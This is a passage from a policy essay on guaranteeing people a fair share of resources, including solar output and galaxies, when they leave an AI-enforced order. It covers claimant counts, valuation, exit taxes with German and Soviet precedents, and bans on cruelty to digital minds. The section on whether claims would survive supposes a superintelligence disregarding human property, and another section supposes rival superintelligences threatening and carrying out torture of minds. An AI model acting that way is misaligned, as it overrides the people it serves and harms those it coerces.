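A drafter could let leavers keep their possessions and also take an equal share of natural resources. An equal share of Earth's land is about 1.8 hectares per person. Dividing the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts among 8.2 billion people gives each about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, over 2,000 times present world energy use. No one can use that share yet, because capturing it would take a vast swarm of collectors around the Sun. The guarantee would need to include either the right to place collectors in particular orbits or a supply of power from someone else's collectors.

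Existing law does not set anyone's share of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there but gives individuals no share of it. On the night of the American elections in November 2026, President Trump called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" in space (Novelly, 2026, *Trump calls for space development on election night*). *Трамп объявил космос «достоянием всех людей»* (2026), a report on the same announcement in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, reports that he called space the heritage of all people while wanting it open to that American presence. People who cannot reach space will gain little from a common heritage there unless somebody decides what they receive from those who can.

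Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space to keep options open. Delay is safe only if nobody can claim anything in the meantime. Forethought warns that if ownership went to whoever arrived first, settlers might burn up much of what they were racing to claim in order to make their probes slightly faster. An exit guarantee could reserve a fraction for leavers now without fixing the total it applies to, so that the fraction would automatically cover any part of space that later came under ownership.

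### Which rule divides it

The table applies four rules to the Sun's output. For division by wealth, it assumes that the ten thousand are a tenth as rich as the average person. For bargaining, it assumes that the coalition would give up at most 100 megawatts to be rid of them, and that the two sides settle halfway.

| Rule | What the ten thousand get | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 4.6 × 10²⁰ watts | One part in 820,000 |
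| Existing wealth | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ watts | A tenth of an equal share |
| Bargaining power | 50 megawatts | Half of what their departure is worth to the coalition |
| Nozick's baseline | 3 megawatts | 300 watts each, for a forager's food and firewood |

Division by wealth has its main effect at the top. The ten thousand lose only nine-tenths, which looks tolerable, but a person with $500 billion, about a thousandth of the world's private wealth, would receive as much as 8.2 million people do under equal shares. The gap could also widen. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz sets out the assumptions behind a forecast by Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell that the most patient investors will end up owning galaxies. These assumptions include that AI replaces all labour, governments redistribute little, and everyone respects private property indefinitely and on any scale. If one fortune then grows by 10 per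 cent a year and another by 8 per cent, the ratio of the first to the second increases more than sixfold in a century.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, Scott Alexander considers a world where a few immortal trillionaires control most of the universe. The best defence of this world is that it may be rich enough for a little redistribution and charity to let even the poor live like kings, but he still finds something wrong with the arrangement. The defence is even weaker for leavers, who would leave the redistribution behind.

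Bargaining would give the coalition a reason to hand over the leavers' share, but it gives least to the people the coalition can most easily ignore, who are the ones the guarantee is for. Nozick's baseline has a similar fault, because it barely rises however rich the coalition becomes. Equal shares would take about a millionth of the pot from the coalition in this case, and officials could calculate them from a population count. That makes them the best of the four rules, though much of their appeal depends on the size of the pot. If the pot held only farmland, every hectare for the leavers would have to come from someone who was using it.

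The most detailed plan for dividing space would distribute claims broadly at first but could end up dividing space largely by wealth. AI Futures published it in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, in an epilogue and a supplement called the Space Governance Plan. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. According to the critic who objected to the epilogue's permanent inequality, people would receive claims on space and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period, so those who were already rich could buy up other people's galaxies. Other options in the plan are to release a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium, and to set a tenth aside for people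 who have behaved altruistically.

### Who counts as a claimant

Dividing resources equally requires a count of people, and anyone who can make more people can change the count. Suppose minds can run on computers, and one man makes a billion copies of himself. If each copy counts, there are 9.2 billion claimants, and he and his copies hold about 11 percent of the total. Each other person's share falls from 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts to 4.1 × 10¹⁶. If ten people did the same, everyone else would lose more than half of their original shares.

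The simplest remedy is to make an original and all its copies divide a single share. One of a billion copies, after living its own life for fifty years, could fairly complain that it was a separate person with only a billionth of a share. If the Sun's output is being divided, a billionth of a share is still 46 megawatts, nearly 20,000 times what the average person uses now, but if it is the Earth's land, a billionth of a share is a patch smaller than a fingernail. So the rule is harsh only where resources are scarce, which is also where copying oneself to claim more shares would harm other people most.

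Children need different treatment, because they are not copies of anyone and did not choose to be born into large families. The guarantee could hold back half the pot and release a thousandth of that reserve each year, to be divided among everyone born that year. About 130 million babies are born each year. If somebody made a billion new people in one year, those people would take 88 per cent of that year's release, which is only 0.04 per cent of the whole pot. Under a simple count, they would take 11 per cent of the pot. But if somebody did this every year, the people they made would eventually take most of the reserve. Anyone who makes new minds in bulk, whether by machine or in artificial wombs, should therefore have to provide those minds' shares.

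AI systems raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a company can start a million instances in an afternoon. If some of them turn out to have interests that matter, they will need resources to live on, and the maker-pays rule would provide them. But the rule would also give companies a financial reason to deny that their systems have interests, so someone else would have to decide which systems do.

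### Who values the assets

Even after the fraction and the claimants are settled, the coalition could shrink the share through its appraisals. Suppose the pot is really worth 82 million, so the ten thousand leavers should get 100. The coalition's appraisers value the pot at 41 million, which cuts the debt to 50. The coalition then pays that debt with an island worth 25 that its appraisers have valued at 50. The leavers get a quarter of what the guarantee promised, though the coalition can use its appraisals to show that it paid the exact fraction.

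The United States was once buyer, regulator and judge of the price in the same land deal. In the late 1880s it wanted the Cherokee Outlet, about six million acres in what is now Oklahoma. Ranchers had offered the Cherokee Nation $3 an acre, and government negotiators offered $1.25. President Harrison then banned cattle from the land, which ended the Cherokees' income from grazing leases and left them little choice but to sell to the government. They got about $1.40 an acre. In the early 1960s, a federal commission awarded the Cherokee Nation another $14.7 million because the price had been too low.

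An enforcer could do the same without sending in appraisers. It could route power lines away from the island it meant to give up, or forbid trade with it, and the island's market value would fall.

A drafter can remove much of this danger by requiring a single price list. The coalition would publish a price for everything in the pot, then use those prices both to calculate what it owes leavers and to charge them for the items they choose. If the coalition halved every price, the leavers' credit would fall from 100 to 50, but everything would cost half as much, so they could still buy things worth 100. The coalition might instead overprice islands and underprice asteroids. The leavers could then take the same fraction of every item, which would be worth 100 whatever the prices, or choose underpriced items and get more.

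This works only if the list is complete and the leavers may choose freely from it. A leaver can't take one part in 820,000 of a power station, so large items would have to come as company shares or as a right to some of the output. The coalition will also want to withhold some things, such as weapons factories. It should still have to include their value in the total used to calculate each share, or it could shrink the shares by labeling anything valuable as a weapon.

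The enforcer can therefore set the prices, but it should not set the fraction or decide what goes on the list. The fraction should be written into the guarantee, and agreed before anyone holds overwhelming force and before people know whether they will be leavers. A tribunal with members chosen by departing communities, by people who stay and by any outside powers should rule on disputes over whether items are missing from the list. It could require each side to name a figure and then pick one of the two, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes. That would discourage leavers from exaggerating what is missing and the coalition from understating it.

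### When to pay, and in what form

A fixed sum soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy. The *AI 2040* scenario includes a citizen's dividend tied to the supply of computing power. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A guarantee written in 2033 might have promised leavers ten years' dividend, or $250,000. Two years later, that would be less than two months' worth. These figures are invented, but with any growth of this kind, the guarantee should promise a fraction of the pot, valued on the day people leave. If the coalition takes three years to process an application, the pot should be valued when that process ends.

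It also matters whether leavers receive capital or only the income from it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks ways of sharing an automated economy's output by how much control they give people. A basic income gives little, because the state decides each year whether to keep paying. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more, since the state owns shares in companies on its citizens' behalf. People have still more control if they own the shares themselves and receive the dividends wherever the company moves. They would have the most control if each person owned particular machines, fitted with a switch to redirect, shut down or destroy them.

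Trammell and Ho do not think payments are bound to stop when the recipients have no control over them. Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly. But the elderly vote, and so do their children, who would otherwise have to support them. Leavers would be gone, and few people still in the coalition would be worse off if payments to leavers stopped. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, but stops paying those who move away for good. An exit share paid only as income could also be cut off, so most of it should be capital that leavers take with them.

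Some of that capital, such as shares in a factory on the coalition's territory, may have to stay behind. A switch would let the owners shut down their part if the coalition stopped sending the profits. But the ten thousand would own only one part in 820,000 of the economy, so the coalition would hardly notice if they switched it all off. The threat would deter the coalition only if millions of other owners joined in. This supports another of Trammell and Ho's points, that widespread ownership may protect the owners' neighbours as well as the owners, which is a reason for the state to distribute capital even if some people would rather have cash.

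Transferring the share in tranches leaves something for people born later to claim and allows corrections if the first division goes badly. The drawback for leavers is that the enforcer holds everything it has not yet transferred. A first tranche of one-tenth would give each leaver 4.6 × 10¹⁵ watts, still about 230 times present world energy use, so they could do without the rest. But a tenth of 1.8 hectares would not feed anyone. The first tranche should therefore be large enough to sustain the community by itself, with later tranches only for what lies beyond that.

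### Whether leavers may sell

The critic of *AI 2040*'s epilogue thinks its great mistake is to let people sell their claims. Each extra mansion or yacht matters less to its owner, but more energy could extend the life of a mind that runs on computers. A person with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. If people's wealth when advanced AI arrives permanently determines these holdings, they also have a reason to grab what they can beforehand and to fight any safety rule that might slow them down.

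He therefore suggests making the shares inalienable, so that people could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. American law already treats Social Security benefits roughly like this. Alternatively, he suggests allocating only the resources within the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each later shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, to a future competition or vote. If matter were evenly spread, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first and the third nineteen times as much, so most of the resources would stay unallocated for a long time.

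How many people would sell is hard to predict. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or about 2.4 per person. If buyers spent the world's entire private wealth of roughly $500 trillion on them, each galaxy would sell for $25,000, and an average holding for about $60,000. Someone with no savings and a sick child would accept that, while someone with a large and secure income might not sell even at a much higher price. So how concentrated ownership becomes depends partly on how poor people are when trading opens, and a waiting period helps only if they become richer during it.

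The critic's main historical evidence is Russia, which in 1992 began giving its citizens 10,000-rouble vouchers for shares in state companies. Inflation soon made that sum tiny. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that later collapsed, and within a decade a few men controlled much of Russian industry. But free trade in vouchers was only part of the cause. Managers and workers could buy large stakes in their own companies on special terms. In 1995 the government also handed banks big holdings in oil and metals companies through auctions that the banks helped to run. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped those auctions, and a plan to auction galaxies would be open to the same abuse.

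Restrictions on sale can also fail if the government controls them. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the United States divided many Native American reservations into individual plots, which the owners could not sell for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials end the restriction early for owners they judged competent, and many of those owners soon lost their land through sales or unpaid taxes. Native American land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The government had declared most of the lost land surplus after handing out the plots, so the restriction on owners never covered it.

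A complete ban on selling shares would hurt leavers more than people who stay. The ten thousand need a hospital and a power plant right away, and an equal share of the Sun includes neither. They might willingly trade most of their sunlight for both. A protected minimum seems better than a ban. Each person could sell the rest of their share or lease it for up to 20 years, but could never sell or lease the minimum. Members could still pool their minimum shares to run the community. The enforcer should have no right to buy from people who have applied to leave but haven't left yet, since it could make their lives miserable until they sold.

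### Whether claims would survive

All of these rules assume that ownership will still be respected after superintelligence arrives. Simon Lermen, in *On owning galaxies*, thinks it unimaginative to expect people to trade shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies. He argues that a superintelligence that could keep the universe would have little reason to honor old share certificates by handing it to a less intelligent species. The main reply is that developers may succeed in making AI follow written instructions, including the law. Existing property rights could then survive because nobody had the time or power to replace them during the transition.

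In Lermen's worst case, an exit guarantee would fail along with every other promise, because it depends on somebody or something upholding rules. A less extreme danger is that property survives in general but later rulers cancel particular claims. They would have a better excuse for this if a few families had bought most of the galaxies, at the price of a used car per galaxy, than if everybody had received an equal share. Equal shares may therefore last longer as well as being fairer, though no one has tested this over comparable periods.

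The kind of asset matters too. An enforcer can dishonour a title to a distant star by doing nothing, but it can take back an island only by sending machines to evict the people living there. If the ten thousand have to choose, they should take the island and its power plant over a title to a far larger share of the stars.

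## Taxes, confiscation and delays that can empty the right

An enforcer that has agreed to a generous share can still take most of it back as people leave. It can tax them, freeze their money or keep them waiting until they give up, without repealing the right to leave. Princes of the Holy Roman Empire charged their emigrants, but Germany in the 1930s is the clearest example of how far such charges can go.

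### The Reich Flight Tax

A banking crisis in 1931 set off a rush to move money out of Germany. That December, before the Nazis came to power, President Hindenburg decreed that people who moved abroad must pay a quarter of their wealth if they had more than 200,000 marks or an income above 20,000 marks a year. Few people were that rich. The Nazis kept the rate but soon lowered the wealth threshold to 50,000 marks, so the tax also fell on middle-class Jews fleeing persecution.

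The flight tax alone would have left these families three-quarters of what they owned. They lost more to exchange controls, which also dated from 1931. Emigrants had to put their remaining money into blocked accounts, and the central bank converted only part of it into foreign currency. Ritschl (2019), in *Financial Destruction*, estimates that they lost 20 per cent of this money in 1934, 65 per cent in 1935, 81 per cent in 1936 and 90 per cent in 1937. The historian Frank Bajohr puts the 1934 loss much higher, at 65 per cent, but his figures also reach 90 per cent by June 1938. By September 1939 the loss on transfers was 96 per cent.

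Suppose a Jewish family decided to leave in 1937. Its house and shop would normally have sold for 100,000 marks, but buyers knew the family had to go, and the best offer was 70,000. That 30,000-mark discount is invented, but the other deductions use Ritschl's rates for 1937.

| Step | Loss (marks) | Left (marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value of the house and shop | – | 100,000 |
| Sale to a buyer who knows the family must leave | 30,000 | 70,000 |
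| Flight tax, 25 per cent of the normal value | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Conversion of 10 per cent into foreign currency | 40,500 | 4,500 |

The family kept 4.5 per cent of its fortune. In 1932, with a modest income, it would have owed no flight tax. The family also paid tax on 30,000 marks that it never received, because tax officials valued property at the price it would fetch under normal business conditions and ignored unusual circumstances.

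Ritschl estimates that between 1933 and 1937 emigrants lost about 250 million marks to the flight tax and twice as much, about 500 million, to blocked accounts, which were not called a tax. His estimate assumes that Jewish emigrants got as much foreign currency as anyone else, which he thinks is clearly untrue, so their real losses were probably larger.

Until 1938 Germany had no comparable tax on Jews who stayed, so they had a strong financial reason not to leave. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government imposed a levy of 20 per cent, later 25 per cent, on the property of Jews who had registered more than 5,000 marks. Staying no longer protected a family's savings, and far more people tried to flee. Late that year, officials cut the foreign currency for emigrants to almost nothing, which trapped many of them.

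The regime's official policy at the time was to make Jews emigrate. Ritschl also finds that the wealth it took from them was small relative to the German economy. So a government may confiscate the property of people who leave even if it wants them gone and hardly needs their money. Likewise, the coalition might want the ten thousand to leave while one of its offices tried to keep everything they owned.

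### The Soviet education tax

On 3 August 1972 the Soviet Union decreed that citizens emigrating to non-socialist countries must repay the state for their higher education. The main targets were Jews who wanted to go to Israel. "We are not in the business of training engineers for Israel," an official explained, according to Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?*

The fees ran from 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, depending on the degree, and someone with a candidate of science degree, roughly a doctorate, owed another 5,100. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* puts the pay of young engineers and scientists at 100 to 120 roubles a month. The lowest fee was therefore more than three years' pay, and the highest, with the additional charge for candidates, was about thirteen years' pay. Each adult also paid 900 roubles to give up citizenship and get an exit visa.

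The state had some reason to ask for repayment, since other taxpayers had paid for these degrees and would lose the graduates' work. But new graduates already had to work for three years wherever the state sent them. Emigrants also lost their pensions, their property and their share of the national wealth, which under the constitution belonged to all citizens equally. Vladimir Mash, an economist at Moscow State University, calculated that these losses exceeded what the state said it was owed. The coalition could make a similar demand by billing the ten thousand for their children's AI tutors, but a fair account would also have to include whatever they left behind.

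The tax meant that young people who went to university might never be able to afford to leave. But if they didn't go, the army could conscript them, and the state could then refuse to let them leave because they knew military secrets.

American opposition ended collection of the tax within eight months. Senator Henry Jackson proposed withholding trade privileges from communist countries that restricted emigration, and more than three-quarters of the Senate backed him. Four days after Jackson introduced the measure in March 1973, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to the Politburo that the tax was endangering a trade agreement for very little money. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. The tax had raised about 4.4 million roubles from 912 people in 1972. Brezhnev had the authorities stop collecting it but saw no need to repeal the law or even to put the new instructions in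 writing.

The original rules allowed exemptions only "in exceptional cases", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Full Texts of Visa Fee Laws*. The Soviet government now used that clause to exempt everyone. In April it assured President Nixon that the exemption had no time limit and made repeal unnecessary, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. This spared the government the embarrassment of repealing the tax, but also left it able to bring the tax back without passing a new law.

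Jackson's measure became law in January 1975 as part of the Jackson-Vanik amendment, but emigration was already falling. The Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights* lists 34,800 emigrants with Israeli visas in 1973, 20,200 in 1974 and 13,200 in 1975. Fewer people may have wanted to move to Israel after the October 1973 war. But the state could still refuse applications, and many of the people it refused lost their jobs and waited for years. Ending the tax did not secure the right to leave because there was no limit on refusals and delays.

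### Exit taxes today

Most modern exit taxes fall on the rise in value of a person's assets, even if the person has not sold them. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so its exit tax, section 877A of the tax code, applies to people who give up their citizenship or long-term permanent residence. It covers those worth at least $2 million, those whose income tax has averaged more than $211,000 a year over five years, and those who cannot certify that they have paid what they owed. The law treats their assets as sold the day before they give up that status.

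For 2026 the IRS exempts the first $910,000 of gain. A woman with a gain of $2 million would pay tax on $1.09 million, or about $259,000 at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent. She could usually postpone payment until she sold the assets, if she provided security and paid interest. After she leaves, Americans who receive large gifts or inheritances from her may owe 40 per cent tax on them.

European courts have focused on when people must pay. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025) summarises the EU Court of Justice's main rulings, though it does so to defend Norway's own tax. In 2004 the court struck down a French exit tax that was meant to prevent tax avoidance but applied to people whatever their reason for leaving. Two years later, it accepted a Dutch tax that people paid only when they sold their shares.

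In later cases about companies, the court let governments calculate the tax at departure and collect it in instalments over five or ten years. It also ruled that governments did not have to reduce the bill if the assets later lost value. In 2016 it applied the same principles to individuals and rejected a Portuguese rule requiring immediate payment. In 2019 it ruled in favour of a German who had moved to Switzerland, because having to pay at once put him at a disadvantage compared with someone who stayed.

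Norway has made its exit tax much stricter. BDO's *Norway National Budget 2025 Makes Amendments to Exit Tax Rules* explains that Norway used to cancel the tax after five years abroad. People who left between late November 2022 and March 2024 could wait until they sold their shares to pay. People who have left since 20 March 2024 must pay within 12 years, whether or not they sell. The rate is 37.84 per cent of gains above 3 million kroner. On a gain of 13 million kroner, the tax is about 3.8 million, payable in 12 interest-free instalments of about 315,000 or all at once at the end of the 12 years. KPMG (2025) notes that if people move back within the 12 years, Norway cancels the tax on shares they still own.

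Stenlund (2026) reported in *Förmögna fruktar nytt skatteförslag i Italien* that Italy's government had proposed a similar tax in its budget for 2027, at 26 per cent of unrealised gains for people who leave with assets of at least €800,000.

A recent proposal in California would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of billionaires. It applied to any billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, even if they left before the vote in November. According to Noonan, Kelly and Chase (2026), an earlier draft would also have charged those who left during 2025 three-quarters of the full amount.

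The date was set early because a tax announced in advance gives people time to escape it. The Hoover Institution reports that six billionaires worth $536 billion publicly left between the filing of the proposal and the January date. Voters rejected the tax (ABC News, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*, 2026). An exit guarantee needs some defence against such backdating, because otherwise nobody could know what leaving would cost until they had left. The guarantee could fix all charges on the day people give notice.

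### Whether taxing gains at the border is fair

Two people start companies in Oslo, and each has a paper gain of 13 million kroner. One stays, sells and pays tax. If the other could avoid Norwegian tax by moving abroad before selling, she would keep millions more, although both had used the same roads, schools and courts. Norway's finance minister, Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, defended the new exit tax rules on these grounds in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Closing tax loopholes by amending the exit tax rules* (2024). The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a right to leave does not have to include a right to escape taxes that everyone else pays.

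A person who leaves may owe tax on a gain before she has the money to pay it. A founder may hold shares that investors value highly but that nobody will buy yet, and if the company fails, she could owe tax on a gain that has disappeared. Deferring the tax helps, but she then owes money to the country she left for up to 12 years.

The gain may also not be real. In a letter about the rules, the law firm Wiersholm (2025) points out that foreigners living in Norway can owe tax just because the krone has fallen. Suppose an American arrives with shares worth $2 million, and they are worth the same when she leaves. If the dollar has risen from 8 kroner to 10, she has gained 4 million kroner on paper and owes about $38,000 in tax on 1 million of it.

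Gains could become a much larger part of people's wealth in an AI-enforced order. If someone owned only shares, and automation raised their value from 1 to 100, Norway's exit tax rate without its allowance would take 37 per cent of her wealth. The Reich Flight Tax would have taken 25 per cent. Whether an exit tax is oppressive therefore depends less on its rate than on whether people who stay pay the same and whether leavers can take the rest with them.

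### The legal test

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not mention what a state may charge for leaving. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a binding treaty, lets a state restrict the right to leave only by law, and only if the restriction is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The restriction must also be consistent with the covenant's other rights. Raising revenue is not on the list of permitted purposes, though a government might argue that taxes protect the rights of others.

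The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained the test in General Comment 27 (1999). A restriction must achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive way of doing so and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must set precise criteria and not give officials unlimited discretion. The committee also objects to passport fees far above the cost of the service, unreasonable delays in issuing travel documents, and harassment of applicants, such as dismissal from their jobs.

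The Soviet tax would fail this test easily. A deferred tax on real gains would probably pass, because it does not stop anyone from leaving. Debts that can keep a person in the country are harder to judge. The United States can refuse or revoke the passport of someone with a large overdue tax debt, which for 2026 means more than $66,000.

In *Riener v. Bulgaria* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test to a businesswoman whom Bulgaria had barred from leaving for nine years over unpaid taxes. The court accepted that a state may use a travel ban to collect a debt, but it ruled against Bulgaria because the authorities had kept the ban in place almost automatically, without considering whether it was still justified.

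These rules give judges a good test but are too vague for an exit guarantee. They set no maximum amount or number of days, so a powerful enforcer could spend decades arguing about what is proportionate while the ten thousand waited.

### Rules for the drafter

The guarantee could begin by capping the total cost of leaving, for example at 10 per cent of what a family owns. The exit share should be exempt from charges, because the guarantee has already fixed its size. To apply the cap, an outside auditor would compare what the family owned a year before it gave notice with what it could use at its destination. The cap would have entitled the German family to arrive with the equivalent of 90,000 marks, whether its losses came from the tax, the blocked account or the forced sale. A cap on taxes alone would not have covered most of these losses.

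An enforcer could get round this cap by making people poor more than a year before they gave notice, perhaps by banning a disfavoured group from its trades. An auditor who looked back five years would catch more of this, but would find it harder to tell persecution from ordinary bad luck. The cap is also unfair in one respect, because some rich people would leave just to pay 10 per cent instead of a higher tax on their gains. An enforcer whose AI systems produce most of the economy's output could afford to lose that revenue.

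A second rule would forbid charging leavers more than people who stay. The comparison has to be with the whole population. In Germany, Jews who stayed also lost much of their property after the levy of 1938, so comparing Jewish emigrants only with them would have made the emigrants' treatment look more equal. The rule should also let leavers wait to pay tax on a gain until they sell, as others do.

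The enforcer could still tax everyone equally and then return the money only to residents. If it took 50 from every person who had 100 and paid residents 5 a year, people who stayed would have their money back in ten years, while people who left at once would have lost half. Auditors could include such payments in the comparison, but they would struggle to value benefits in kind, such as free medical care for residents only.

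Requests to leave need a deadline after which permission is automatic. If the enforcer had not raised a valid objection within 90 days, the ten thousand people could go, and the enforcer would owe them their share on the day the deadline passed. The 90 days would start when an independent office received their notice, because otherwise officials could delay the start by repeatedly returning the form as incomplete. A dispute over money should never stop anyone from leaving. A neutral party could hold the disputed sum while the people left.

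The enforcer may still control the only ships. It could grant permission on the ninetieth day, then announce that every ship needed repairs until spring. The guarantee could require the enforcer to hand over transport in advance, but with overwhelming force it could still block the harbour. It could also make the 90 days so unpleasant that people withdrew their requests to leave.

Someone other than the tax collector should value what people own, since a rule that values assets too highly can raise a tax without changing its rate. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, argued that the rules for valuing some assets under California's proposed billionaire tax would push the real rate well above 5 per cent, according to InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank* (2026).

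An honest valuation would not have helped the German family, however, because 100,000 marks was a fair estimate of what its property was worth in normal times, but nobody would pay that much. The guarantee should therefore let leavers sell their property to the enforcer at the value used to tax them. The family could then have sold to the state for 100,000 marks, paid 25,000 in tax and had 75,000 left instead of 45,000.

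The enforcer might respond by putting pressure on the valuers, so neither side should be able to appoint or dismiss them alone. The enforcer might also pay the full price in money that the leavers could not spend anywhere else, as Germany did with its blocked accounts. The guarantee should let leavers choose to be paid in goods they can use on the island, such as fuel, machines and medicine.

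## Conditions that go on binding people after they leave

Some of the equipment that the ten thousand take to their island could do serious harm. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make viruses, and a large computer might one day run minds that suffer. The coalition will therefore want some rules to keep binding the ten thousand after they leave. Almost every design for an order that people can leave includes such rules. Nozick's communities may not force their way of life on one another, Archipelago's may not pollute each other's islands, and Neyman's AI would stop anyone from building a rival to it.

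Groups that leave also have a reason to want some conditions, because other groups will leave too. If a thousand communities leave and each has a 1 per cent chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given century, about ten will attempt it. Forethought makes this argument about space, where it expects billions of galaxies with millions of settled star systems in each. Even if only one system in a billion went badly wrong, about a million systems would.

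The conditions in these designs guard against attacks on others, catastrophes that cross borders, wasteful races for resources, and cruelty inside the departing community.

### Harm to outsiders

A ban on attacking others is the easiest condition to justify, and it is fairly easy to check because an invasion needs factories and launch sites that outsiders can see. If defending turns out to take far fewer resources than attacking, communities could mostly protect themselves and would need the ban less.

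Defences help less against a catastrophe that spreads by itself. An engineered virus released on the island could reach the mainland before anyone knew it existed. Forethought's most extreme example is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops into a more stable state and destroys every particle in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. No warning could outrun the bubble. Triggering this may be physically impossible, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do it. Threatening to punish people afterwards is no use here, so the condition has to stop them beforehand.

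A race for resources harms everyone who takes part. Suppose two communities want an unclaimed star worth 100, and each can burn 30 of its own resources to send a faster probe. If neither does, each has an even chance of arriving first, which is worth 50. If only one does, it gets the star and ends up with 70, while the other gets nothing. So both burn the 30, and each again has an even chance and can expect 50 − 30 = 20. Both would be better off under a rule against racing. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much of a star's energy settlers could burn this way, so the waste might be small.

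The guarantee could settle who owns which star before anyone sets out, which would be less intrusive than inspecting everyone's probes. If others respect those titles, a community gains nothing by arriving first. An exit share with a fixed claim in space would therefore remove much of the need for this condition.

### Minds that suffer

Cruelty inside a community is harder to deal with, because it may not hurt outsiders. The right to leave would give adults on the island some protection, but animals and digital minds could not use that right without help. Dickens warns that liberal institutions protect only those who can assert their rights, and points out that factory-farmed chickens will not get their own superintelligent assistants.

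The number of digital victims could be enormous. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that the right kind of computation would be conscious whatever hardware it ran on, and that running the same program twice would produce twice as much experience. Suppose a digital mind needed 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, though present computers are probably nowhere near that efficient. An equal share of the Sun's output would then let the ten thousand run nearly three billion times as many minds as there are people alive. Even the three megawatts they would get under Nozick's baseline would be enough for 150,000 minds, or fifteen for each member.

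People might make such minds suffer without being sadists. A company could find an unusually compliant digital worker and copy it millions of times, which Bostrom and Shulman fear would create a vast exploited underclass. An AI writing a novel could model a grieving character in such detail that the character really grieved. Bostrom and Shulman call it "mind crime" when an AI creates minds within its own thoughts and abuses them. Dickens adds that rival superintelligences might threaten torture to get their way and then carry out the threat. A community on the island could likewise threaten to torment a billion minds unless the coalition paid it.

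If a community a hundred light-years away began torturing digital minds, outsiders might be unable to stop it. The news would take a century to reach them, and a rescue force would need at least another century to get there. By then, minds running a thousand times faster than a human brain would have suffered for 200,000 years of their own time. The rescuers might also fail, because the strong defences that protected the leavers from a greedy enforcer would also protect the torturers. Forethought therefore wants its nightwatchman to be present from the start.

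Distance and defences weaken the case for most other conditions, but they strengthen the case for a ban on cruelty. Forethought concedes that suffering could continue after its nightwatchmen switched themselves off, and thinks most lives might be lived after that point. If the ban lapsed then, most of its possible victims could be left unprotected.

### What the ban would cover

*AI 2040* gives everyone a set of universal rights, including rules against slavery and torture. In its supplement on space, AI Futures Project admits that finding the precise bounds of these rules might take "non-trivial reflection" by superintelligent AI. It asks what counts as a negative experience, and whether a bad one might be acceptable if a very good life required it.

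The drafter first has to decide which systems can suffer. A faithful copy of a human brain is the clearest candidate. But Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple physical systems are conscious to some degree, though they think these theories or readings could be wrong. The community could lawfully torture billions of minds if the guarantee used too narrow a theory, while too broad a theory could let the coalition object to almost any computer on the island.

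It is also unclear what counts as mistreatment. Marathon runners and mourners feel pain without being tortured. Slavery usually means forcing people to work against their will, but a developer might build a mind that loves its work and never wants to stop. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they doubt that engineered consent is enough protection. They would also avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it approved of having been created.

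One commenter on *AI 2040* asked why, if people's AI systems were good enough philosophers to define torture, they should write a cosmic treaty before solving the rest of moral philosophy. AI Futures Project replied that it had wanted to give a concrete example of what a solution might look like, and agreed that making AI philosophically competent could be very difficult. Leavers may not want to wait for philosophically competent AI. A workable ban on torture could start with the clear cases, such as prolonged agony in copies of human brains and in minds that work in much the same way, and leave the doubtful ones for later. It would miss some suffering in stranger minds, which is a real drawback, but a ban covering anything that might conceivably suffer would give the coalition control of every computer the leavers own.

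### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector on the island could use the electricity meter to tell how much computing a computer is doing, but not whether it is running a weather forecast or a mind in pain. Forethought illustrates this with two trading partners in different galaxies. One has promised to run copies of the other but would rather run "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. From a distance, the copies and the hedonium would look about the same.

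So the inspector must look inside the machine. She could count the chips and read their logs, but someone could have falsified the logs. She would then need the program and its data, and proof that the machine is really running them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide, and some methods let a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout. Even with full access, she would still need a theory of suffering to interpret what she found.

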